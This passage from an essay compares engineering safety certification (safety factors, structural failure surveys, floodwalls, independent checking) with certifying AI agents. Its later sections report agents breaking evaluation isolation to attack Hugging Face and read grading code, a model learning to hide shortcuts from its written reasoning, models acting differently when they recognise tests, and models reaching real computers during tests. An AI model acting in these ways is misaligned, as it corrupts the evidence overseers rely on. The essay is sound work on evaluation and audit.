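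S never exceeds L. It starts at zero, which is below L. An accepted payment leaves S at or below L, because the gateway checked the sum first, and a refused one leaves S unchanged. The proof makes no assumption about the agent, so it holds for any model, including one that does not exist yet. It does need several assumptions about the world:

- The agent has no other way to spend money, such as a company credit card.
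- The gateway handles one request at a time. Otherwise two requests for €60,000 could both find a total of zero, and both would go through.
- The agent cannot change the limit or reset the total.
- The bank makes each payment once, in the amount and currency requested.
- The program in use is the one in the proof, and the computer executes it correctly.

The second assumption is easy to miss. Khlaaf uses this kind of collision between two parts of a program as an example of a systematic software failure. Proofs about larger programs depend on similar assumptions. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 operating-system kernel matched their specification, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly.

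The theorem guarantees a limit on how much money leaves the account, but not that the recipients are owed it. To prove that the agent never pays a forged invoice, someone would first have to define "forged" in terms of what the agent can read, and a good forgery reads exactly like a genuine invoice. More generally, Lee and colleagues note that developers train AI models instead of building them to a full specification of their behaviour, so there is usually no specification to prove them against.

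Provable rules therefore tend to be narrow, and they can contain their own assumptions. In an example from Khlaaf, an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or turn at more than 2 metres per second squared. An engineer might prove that a car's controller obeys this rule, but the rule would not protect another driver who was speeding.

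### Rigour of process

Aircraft software has to meet a different kind of fixed requirement. Certifiers cannot measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so they check how carefully the developer worked. The standard, DO-178C, sets the required level of rigor according to the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests have to exercise |
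|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code required |

Suppose a program asks the accountant for approval if an invoice is above €5,000 or the supplier is new. Level B requires only two tests, one that leads to a request for approval and one that does not. Level A requires three: a small invoice from a known supplier, a large one from a known supplier, and a small one from a new supplier. Together, these three show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

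IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Engineers calculate this rate for random hardware faults, but for software the standard recommends development techniques for each level. This focus on how people produced the design fits Khlaaf's view that software failures are systematic.

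Nobody has calibrated these levels to failure rates. Aviation rules allow a hazardous failure to be 100 times as likely as a catastrophic one, but level A adds only two objectives to those of level B, plus more independent checking. No one can show that this makes the software 100 times as reliable. The extra work addresses a known uncertainty, the chance of an undiscovered design error, and an auditor can verify that the developer did the work.

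The same checks can be uninformative for a neural network. A typical language model performs the same sequence of arithmetic on every input, so a single test can execute every statement in the program and reveal almost nothing about how the model treats forgeries. A reviewer also cannot trace any one of the model's billions of parameters to a written requirement.

### Adapting process standards to AI

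Standards bodies have tried to replace the missing checks. In 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed "learning assurance", which extends scrutiny to the training data, the training process and how well the model handles new inputs. The guidance covered systems that assist or work with people, but not the most autonomous ones. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those that no known method can bring up to the required standard. The third class is useful because it lets a certifier refuse a certificate when the available methods are not good enough.

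Khlaaf recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, an American military standard for system safety, and adding a precise operating domain. For software, the standard sets how much analysis and testing the developer must do based on the severity of the worst accident and the software's degree of control, from fully autonomous to none. This suits agents well because a company usually knows what an agent may do without approval long before it knows how often the agent fails. The company could reduce the required work by having the accountant approve more payments, provided the accountant actually reads them.

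Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each template connects a claim to evidence through an explicit argument. For the invoice agent, the claim might be that it cannot send more than €100,000 a day. The argument would be the proof about the gateway, and the evidence would include a check that the agent has no other access to money. Lee and colleagues also propose linking claims to live measurements, so that a model update prompts a new review.

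Anthropic has moved its policy in the same direction, and now mostly asks for a "strong argument" where earlier versions listed specific controls. The company found fixed lists too rigid, but acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is. It concludes that third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

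## Errors that the safety calculation leaves out

A safety factor or a reliability index describes a structure designed and built as the calculation assumes. When investigators examine damaged buildings, they usually find a mistake, such as a forgotten load, a missing bolt or a failure mode that nobody checked, rather than a sound structure that met an unusually heavy load. AI agents are open to similar mistakes and, unlike buildings, may also behave differently when someone tests them.

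### Surveys of structural failures

The best-known survey, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (Matousek and Schneider, 1976), is a Swiss study that describes 800 cases of structural damage using the same criteria. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, reports that the cases came from insurance companies. Schuppener and Heibaum summarise the Swiss study's main finding as being that conventional safety factors cover random variation in loads and materials well, so most damage must have other causes.

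Matousek and Schneider also asked whether anyone had taken account of the influence that started the damage. The answers for 723 cases were as follows.

| Treatment of the influence before the damage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody considered it | 26% |
| Somebody considered it incorrectly | 26% |
| Somebody considered it insufficiently | 16% |
| Somebody considered it and accepted the risk | 22% |
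| Unknown | 10% |

Only the fourth row resembles what a calculated failure probability describes. In 68% of cases, the people responsible had overlooked or misjudged the influence. Most of the damage appeared during construction, but the errors behind it arose about equally often in design (37%) and in construction (35%).

In 1981 the engineer A. C. Walker published a study of 120 building failures. Larger safety factors could have prevented about 10% of them. The most common cause, at 36%, was a poor understanding of the loads or of how the structure would behave. None of the failures came mainly from an unfavourable variation or combination of loads, which load factors are meant to cover.

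Later surveys show a similar pattern. Frühwald attributes 41.5% of 127 failures in timber structures to poor or missing strength design, and only about 11% to the wood or its processing. In one timber roof, the failure began at a joint where the builders had fitted only 7 of the 33 steel dowels. If strength is proportional to the number of dowels, the joint would have needed a safety factor of almost five to survive.

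Terwel and colleagues compared 741 Dutch cases from newspaper reports, arbitration awards and a confidential reporting system, and found that human error caused most of them. They separately describe the collapse of a roof on an extension to FC Twente's football stadium, which killed two people during construction in 2011. Essential connecting bars were missing, and workers had removed temporary bracing to put up safety nets. The Dutch Safety Board partly blamed unjustified trust between the firms, which had built an earlier extension together without trouble.

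Failures from ordinary variation are rare partly because safety factors prevent them, and they would become more common if code writers reduced the factors. The surveys also have a selection problem, because insurers and newspapers hear about errors that cause damage but not about the same errors in buildings that stand. In the Dutch confidential reporting system, 84% of reports involved no damage, mostly because somebody had caught the mistake in time.

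"Human error" is also a broad category. *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024) cites the objection that people apply the label in hindsight. If a designer followed the code of the day but met a problem its writers had missed, the failure can count as carelessness in one survey and bad luck in another. The exact percentages should therefore be given little weight, but the surveys consistently show that random variation is a minor cause.

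### How much the omission matters

Schuppener and Heibaum report that in 1994 Schneider judged the probability of serious errors to be generally 10 to 100 times the theoretical probability of failure. Although this was a judgment rather than a measurement, it is enough to show that effort might be best spent on addressing such errors.

The European target β of 3.8 over 50 years corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.007%. At the top of Schneider's range, 0.7% of structures would contain a serious error. If one in ten of these errors led to failure, 0.07% of structures would fail because of errors, ten times as many as the calculation covers. Raising the target to 4.3 would almost eliminate the calculated failures but reduce total failures by only 8%. A checker who caught half of the serious errors would reduce the total by about 45%. This comparison slightly understates the benefit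 of the higher target, because extra strength also helps a structure survive some errors.

Ellingwood, who had led the work on the American load factors, pointed out in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987) that errors in planning, design, construction and use cause most structural failures and most of the cost of damage. The new probability-based codes treated randomness and modelling uncertainty more rationally than the old ones, but still took no account of errors in design and construction. Thorburn and MacArthur go further, arguing that too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk. In their view, adjusting the factors affects cost and everyday performance, while gross errors are the greatest danger to the public.

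### Calculated and actual collapse rates

Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, compared the median calculated failure probability with the median observed rate of collapse for several kinds of structure. For most kinds, the observed rate was lower than the calculated probability, even though such common errors should make it much higher.

| Type of structure | Calculated failures per year | Observed collapses per year | Calculated / observed |
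|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 3.2 |
| Tunnels | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,700 | 2.5 |
| Bridges | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8,500 | 1.7 |
| Retaining walls | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,200 | 1.7 |
| Dams | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 3,300 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power plants | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.9 |

Proske attributes the difference to "implicit safety", protection that the calculation does not count, such as quality control and conservative assumptions. A calculated failure also does not necessarily mean collapse, because neighbouring members may still carry the load. These reserves can absorb many errors.

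The figures for buildings are the weakest. Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, took them from 21 publications whose calculated probabilities ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion per year. The ratio of 3.2 excludes earthquakes and floods. With both included, it could be anything from just below 1 to well over 20.

Ren reports the opposite, that calculated reliability tends to be higher than observed reliability, and says scholars often blame human error for the gap. Part of the disagreement is about which calculation to use. At the observed rate, about 0.017% of buildings would collapse in 50 years. This is a third of what the published calculations imply, but more than twice the 0.007% that corresponds to the Eurocode target. The comparison with the Eurocode target is rough because the worldwide observed rate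 includes countries that do not use the Eurocodes.

A calculated failure rate can match the observed rate and still be misleading. Proske (2019) found good agreement between the two for bridges. But rivers are the main cause of bridge collapses, often because they wash away the soil around the foundations. A calculation of girder strength can give roughly the right number of collapses while leaving out their main cause.

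Proske and Schmid also found high collapse rates in various developing countries, where observers often blame human error and poor training. They conclude that if this explanation is correct, the safety concept of modern codes applies there only to a limited extent, because it generally excludes human error. The same factor of 1.5 offers less protection where nobody checks the drawings or visits the site. Safety factors borrowed for AI agents without similar checking would also offer less protection.

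### The New Orleans floodwalls

On 29 August 2005, Hurricane Katrina drove water from Lake Pontchartrain into the canals of New Orleans. Along the 17th Street Canal, concrete walls stood on earth levees, and a row of interlocking steel sheets anchored each wall in the soil. The designers had checked whether the levee would slide away from the canal, using a target safety factor of 1.3.

Investigators concluded that four walls of this type collapsed before the water reached the level they were designed for. The Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Report Details 17th Street Levee's Failure* describes the first official findings on how this happened at the 17th Street Canal. As the canal filled, the top of the wall tilted towards the houses, opening a gap between the steel sheets and the soil on the canal side. Water filled the gap and pressed on the buried part of the wall as well as the exposed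 part, and the soil on the canal side no longer helped to hold the levee in place.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the push on the levee is 100 units and the soil can resist 130, a safety factor of 1.3. If the gap removes a quarter of the resistance and adds a fifth to the push, the soil can resist 97.5 units against a push of 120. The safety factor falls to 0.81 and the levee slides, even though the arithmetic in the original calculation was correct.

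The gap was one of several causes. The designs also failed to allow for variation in soil strength and for critical water pressures beneath the levees. A larger safety factor would have helped with weak soil, and in the invented example a factor of 1.6 would also have covered the gap. But a designer who did not know about the gap would have had no reason to choose 1.6 over 1.4.

A more elaborate probabilistic calculation of the same sliding failure would have had the same omission. Ren observes that many models represent human error by changing the distribution of a load or a strength in the limit state equation. These models cannot represent the error of forgetting a limit state, because the calculation then contains no equation for it.

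The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *New Orleans Levee Systems* (2006) judged the city's flood protection to be about 1,000 times less reliable than is conventional for American dams, and argued that systems protecting such large populations should aim for similar safety. The damage also depended heavily on how the walls failed, because water stops spilling over an intact wall when the surge falls but can keep flowing through a breach. By one official estimate, breaches increased the flooding by at least 300%.

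### Ronan Point and rules for unforeseen causes

Structural engineers deal with causes they cannot foresee deterministically, by limiting how far any local failure can spread. The partial collapse of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in London, prompted this approach after it killed four people on 16 May 1968. A gas explosion on the 18th floor blew out the wall panels at one corner. The floors above lost their support and fell, and their weight brought down the corner below.

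The builders had assembled the block from large factory-made concrete panels. *Structural design failures* explains that British designers assessed such buildings with a code written mainly for frames of beams and columns cast on site. The code did not cover everything that mattered for panels, and many designers never asked whether it did. A later investigation of Britain's high-rise panel buildings found many major design deficiencies. A larger safety factor on the weight the panels carried would have done little to hold them in place against an outward push.

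The rules that followed aim to prevent collapse disproportionate to its cause. Under one Eurocode method for larger buildings, the designer imagines removing each column or section of load-bearing wall in turn and checks how much of the building would fall. The recommended limit is 15% of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two adjacent storeys. If removing a column would bring down more than that, the designer can make it a "key element", able to withstand a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre from any direction, roughly the weight of three and a half tonnes on every square metre.

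The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely an explosion is, or even to name a cause. The column could be lost to gas, a lorry or a mistake in the drawings. The rule therefore differs from the "hazard scenario" approach that the Swiss engineer Vollenweider recommended to his German colleagues in the 1980s, which requires someone to think of the hazard.

The rule still assumes that the rest of the building is sound. If every floor has the same faulty joint, calculating the effect of removing one wall will not reveal the fault, and the real building may collapse much further than predicted. Robustness rules therefore protect better against a single local failure than against an error repeated throughout the structure. Copies of an AI agent that share one model have this kind of repeated error, because any fault in the model is present in every copy.

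In 2024, 56 years after the Ronan Point collapse, the European Commission's *Just published* announced a technical report that describes robustness as a developing field and offers new proposals as a basis for a common European approach. Vrouwenvelder acknowledges that reliability analysis should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that in practice engineers still also rely on robustness and quality assurance.

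A certifier can apply the same idea to the invoice agent by removing one safeguard at a time. If the accountant approves every request without reading it, the gateway's cap still limits the loss to €100,000 a day. If the cap fails instead, the loss could reach the full account balance, so the gateway is a key element and deserves the most careful checking.

### Safety factors and unknown probabilities

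In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, but that most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to provide an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

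The engineering record supports the part of the argument that puts better checking ahead of a higher target. The earlier comparison of the two used doubtful numbers, but checking would still be the better use of resources even if Schneider's estimate were several times too high.

A safety factor protects only against causes of failure that act through the part or mechanism to which it was applied. A factor of 5/3 on a steel beam protects against anything that removes less than 40% of the beam's strength, whether it is rust, a bad delivery or something nobody has thought of. As Doorn and Hansson contend, the designer does not need to know the probability of any of these. But the factor gives no protection against a cause that acts elsewhere, such as a failed support. At New Orleans, the gap changed the mechanism to which the designers had applied their factor.

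So a safety factor can make up for not knowing how likely a danger is, but not for failing to recognise how the structure will fail. On the German panel, Smoltczyk objected to probabilities on the grounds that damage usually comes from undetected hazards. His objection therefore applies to safety factors as well.

For agents, this is a reason to prefer margins on outcomes, such as the cap on daily payments, to margins on causes. A margin on an agent's score in a forgery test protects only against forgeries, and perhaps only against the kinds tested.

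### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Tests of AI agents depend on assumptions about the agents' surroundings as well as the agents themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

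The failed isolation resembles the gap behind the floodwall. The evaluation may have measured the agents' skills correctly, but its safety depended on a barrier that failed. A certificate based only on the number of tasks the agents completed would have left out the break-in.

Communication between agents also undermines the statistics. A certifier who runs 1,200 isolated agents may be able to count them as 1,200 independent trials. If the agents exchange information, one discovery can change the behaviour of hundreds, and the number of independent trials may be closer to one. Even without communication, copies tend to fail together because they share a model.

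According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in a related incident on 19 July. Such interference is worse for a certifier than an ordinary failure because it can corrupt the record used to calculate the failure rate. Adding a margin to a score doesn't help if the agent can reach the program that calculates the score.

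### A measurement spoiled by training

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that made this evidence less reliable. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

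If a model takes 1,000 shortcuts, someone who relies on its reasoning to find them will miss 112 at the first rate and 364 at the second. Judged by the open discussion alone, the training looked like a large improvement, but less open discussion can also mean that more of the shortcuts are hidden.

Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy keeps the reasoning more useful as evidence, but the 11.2% shows that a reader would miss some shortcuts even before the penalty takes full effect. The accident also means that a certifier cannot judge the evidence from the finished model alone, because reasoning that mentions few shortcuts could come from a model that takes few or from one that has learned not to mention them.

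### Models that recognise tests

A model can also distort a measurement by recognising that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Both humans and models found tests easier to recognise in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

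Recognising a test matters if it changes behaviour, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that it does. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, when they were more aware of being evaluated. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. The agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised a test and also tried to find out how it worked.

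If an agent takes more care when it recognises a test, its certified failure rate can be much too low. Suppose the invoice agent handles 300,000 test invoices without a misdirected payment, enough to support its limit of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence. If it recognises 90% of the test invoices and takes special care with those, only the other 30,000 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. They support a limit of one in 10,000, which is ten times the certified limit. If it recognises all of them, the test provides no direct evidence about ordinary behaviour, however many invoices the certifier adds.

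### Why soil is easier to investigate

A site investigation can miss a pocket of peat, but the peat's location does not depend on where the engineer drills. The engineer can therefore reduce the uncertainty by drilling more holes. If peat lies under 5% of a site, 20 boreholes at random locations have a 36% chance of missing it, and 60 have a 5% chance. Drilling also disturbs the soil, and a disturbed sample can give a misleading strength, but the disturbance does not depend on which result would get the foundation approved.

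An agent can behave differently when it is being tested, even if it has no wish to deceive. If a developer retrains an agent whenever it fails a test and releases the first version that passes, the process favours any change that improves the test result, including one that works only on tests. This is like treating the ground only around the boreholes. More tests of the same kind may then reinforce the behaviour instead of exposing it.

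This may happen, but training on test failures can also teach an agent to handle invoices better. A certifier can compare the two explanations with new tests that the developer has never seen. New tests lose some of their value once their results influence training, so the certifier needs a continuing supply. The certifier can also check a random sample of the agent's real payments. If nobody chooses the sample until the work is done, the agent cannot treat the sampled payments as tests, but some of the money may be gone by then.

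## What an outside auditor can check

An auditor who receives a developer's certificate and test results still has to decide what to trust and what to verify. The work divides into four checks, described below for the invoice agent, whose certificate allows fewer than one misdirected payment in 100,000.

1. Arithmetic: whether 300,000 test payments without a misdirected one support that limit at 95% confidence.
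2. Inputs: whether the developer really ran 300,000 invoices, drew them at random and marked the results correctly.
3. Model: whether the calculation represents the ways the agent can fail. It assumes, for example, that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use.
4. Match: whether the agent now paying invoices is the one the developer tested, with the same model, tools and permissions.

Each kind of criterion makes some of these checks easy and others hard.

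| Criterion | Easiest check | Hardest check |
|---|---|---|
| Single safety factor | Arithmetic, a single division | Model: whether the structure will fail in the way the factor covers |
| Load and resistance factors | Arithmetic, though there may be dozens of load combinations | Inputs: the characteristic values, especially for soil |
| Reliability index | Arithmetic, given the same software and distributions | Inputs: the tails of the distributions |
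| Measured failure rate | Arithmetic, a single line | Model: whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use |
| Daily cap on payments | Arithmetic, from the payment log | Match: whether the agent has another route to the money |
| Capability threshold | Match: whether the released model is the tested one | Model: whether the tests bring out everything the model can do |

An outside auditor who reaches the same verdict from the same inputs has checked only the arithmetic, which is usually the easiest part to check. Standardised distributions and failure limits set by a regulator help with that check, but two honestly run tests of an agent close to the limit can still disagree by chance.

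### Engineers working the same design

European geotechnical engineers have twice compared their answers to the same problems. For a 2005 workshop in Dublin, engineers from several countries worked ten design examples, including foundations, piles and retaining walls, under Eurocode 7. The organisers supplied the soil properties, but the designs still differed widely. Countries had chosen different design approaches, and the code often lets designers choose the formula for a resistance. For a second round, which ended with a 2010 workshop in Pavia, the organisers supplied raw results from site investigations, so participants had to choose the characteristic values themselves. Those values also varied widely.

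Two engineers can apply the same formula correctly and get different strengths. In the earlier clay example, ten tests with an average of 100 kilopascals let the designer assume a strength of 83. A second engineer decides that the two weakest samples, both at 60, were damaged during drilling, and leaves them out. The other eight average 110 with a variation of 22%, and the same formula gives 94. An auditor can confirm both results in a minute, but needs the drilling records, and perhaps a conversation with the driller, to choose between them.

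### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

Probabilistic analysts have made a more detailed comparison. In the ASSURANCE project, seven European teams analysed the risk from the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the results. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, could join one site visit, and saw the answers to one another's questions.

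Six of the teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. The organisers found that the teams had interpreted the plant data differently, so they specified details such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and collected new estimates. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the accidents.

| Accident | First estimates | After fixing the plant data |
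|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Road tanker ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes came from factual errors that anyone at the plant could have corrected. For one pipeline, the teams assumed lengths from 10 metres to a kilometre, and some ignored the hours when a pipe was not in use. The rest of the disagreement came from judgment. Teams used different databases of equipment failures, took different numbers from the same database, or counted different causes of failure.

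Lauridsen and colleagues say the estimates after the correction basically differ by a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. Their figures contain other exceptions. The estimates for the road tanker moved further apart because one team's new figure was more than 600 times its old one.

The most instructive case is the accident involving the truck's unloading arm, which one team divided into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. The team had failure data only for the first cause, so it guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues call the outlying estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but the team behind it had considered mistakes by drivers and fitters as well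 as equipment failure. Discarding the outlier would bring the estimates closer together, but an auditor who did so might overlook a real cause of failure.

The teams agreed much more closely on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. In their first estimates, all six rated a road tanker rupture least likely, and four rated failure of the ship's unloading arm most likely. Like notional failure probabilities, the estimates were more useful for comparison than as absolute numbers.

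The seventh team used a deterministic method, counting the independent barriers that had to fail before each accident. The team rated the failure of the ship's arm among the least likely accidents because more than three barriers had to fail first. A barrier count is easy to audit, but it treats weak and strong barriers alike. The same would be true of a certificate that listed an agent's safeguards without testing them.

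The teams also disagreed when they applied fixed limits. One planning rule keeps people out of the area where ammonia in the air could reach 6,200 parts per million, a level that would kill about 1% of those exposed for half an hour. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the teams' estimates of how far that area would extend ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, a nearly sevenfold difference. A probabilistic rule, which limits a resident's risk of death to one in a million per year, gave distances from 820 to 1,676 metres, which differ by a factor of about two. But when the limit was one in 100,000 per year, the distances ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, a more than tenfold difference, so neither kind of rule was consistently easier to reproduce.

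The teams disagreed partly because they interpreted the same term differently. For the refrigerated tank, some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole tank vanished at once. Others assumed that the steel broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof gave way. A fixed format therefore removes disagreement about the rule only if it also defines the event, and teams can still disagree about the inputs and the model.

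A team's own error range can't replace a second team's answer. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which the teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread between their answers.

Even so, the teams that calculated the total risk all found that the plant exceeded the limit in a Dutch criterion. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the criterion would tolerate an accident that killed 10 people, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant to bring out differences. Assessors' estimates can differ by a factor of 100 and still lead to the same verdict if the system is far enough from the limit.

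### Independent checking in construction

In 1970, steel box girder bridges collapsed during construction at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne. A British committee of inquiry then recommended independent checks of such designs. British road authorities now sort structures by complexity, and for the most complex they require a checker from a separate organisation that they accept. The checker analyses the structure without exchanging calculations with the designer, and both sign certificates.

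Germany uses state-recognised checking engineers. Traditionally the building authority appoints the engineer and a public schedule sets the fee, so an engineer cannot win work by charging less. The engineer receives the designer's calculations and drawings, makes comparison calculations, and visits the site, for example to inspect the steel bars before the builders cover them with concrete. Because the engineer acts for the state, the state is generally liable to people harmed by a negligent check. The designer remains liable for the design.

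Most structures get less scrutiny than this. EN 1990 describes three levels of design supervision: designers check their own work, colleagues check it, or another organisation does. The level depends on how serious a failure would be.

The errors a checker can find depend on what the checker receives. Reading the designer's calculations reveals slips quickly, but the checker may miss a limit state the designer forgot. A checker who starts from the drawings has to choose a model, which exposes any difference from the designer's model. This still fails when both people learned the same incomplete method, and such a check could easily have missed the gap behind the New Orleans floodwalls. The site visit checks whether the building matches the drawings, which recalculation can't do.

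### Audits of AI developers

AI developers have no equivalent of the German checking engineer yet. Illinois passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Each company will choose its own auditor. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, by 31 January 2027.

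An audit can range from a week with a finished model to permanent access to a company's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest covers time-limited audits of particular systems, and the highest requires continuous verification that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The levels grade how much an audit can establish, so a dangerous system could undergo an audit at the highest level and fail. Publishing the level with the verdict would let readers tell a thorough pass from a superficial one.

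Lee and colleagues suggest that a government body or an accredited third party check that a developer's evidence is authentic and complete. They also suggest that a registry keep each validated version, so that later auditors can trace what changed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best public example of an AI audit so far concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but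 it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

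The structure of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes it hard to audit. The argument rests on eight main claims, one of which is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic concludes "unlikely" from two of these and "somewhat unlikely" from the other two.

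An auditor cannot check this step, because no rule sets out how two of each combine to give "very unlikely". If the four lines are independent, together they could be much stronger than any one of them. But if they all depend on models behaving the same way whether or not they are being tested, each adds little to the others. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Replacing the words with percentages would make the step repeatable, but the auditor would still need to know how far the four lines share the same errors.

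The reviewers' agreement therefore resembles the unanimous verdict on the ammonia store. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is far from the limit, so large errors in the rest of the argument do not change the conclusion. But models become more capable within months, and agreement will then depend on the safeguards and alignment evidence that the reviewers found weaker.

In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. METR agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model for its small sample and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". An outsider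 can find such an error only with access to the responses, or at least to an accurate count of them.

Anyone who audits agents will find correct conclusions supported by faulty arguments, and has to decide in advance whether a certificate approves the conclusion or the argument. A building checker who finds a strong enough beam but a faulty calculation would normally send the calculation back, because the next designer may copy it. Requiring a sound argument is also the safer rule for AI models, since developers reuse the same argument for each new model.

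### Tests that were not what they seemed

Preparing for an audit can also uncover mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

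Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The review relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of Claude models. An auditor could test it by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewer finds.

For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a supposed test bank that is actually the real bank. The certifier would have counted the failures and done the arithmetic correctly, but the test conditions would not match those on the certificate. An auditor can discover this only by examining the agent's connections, as a checking engineer examines the steel.

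### Access, publication and independence

The information METR receives has varied considerably between reviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and mainly disputed how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were, given that models can recognise tests. For that review, METR had access to five passages withheld from the public and answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied the main evidence, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, received no payment, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. In terms of the four checks, METR could examine the reasoning but had to take most of the inputs on trust.

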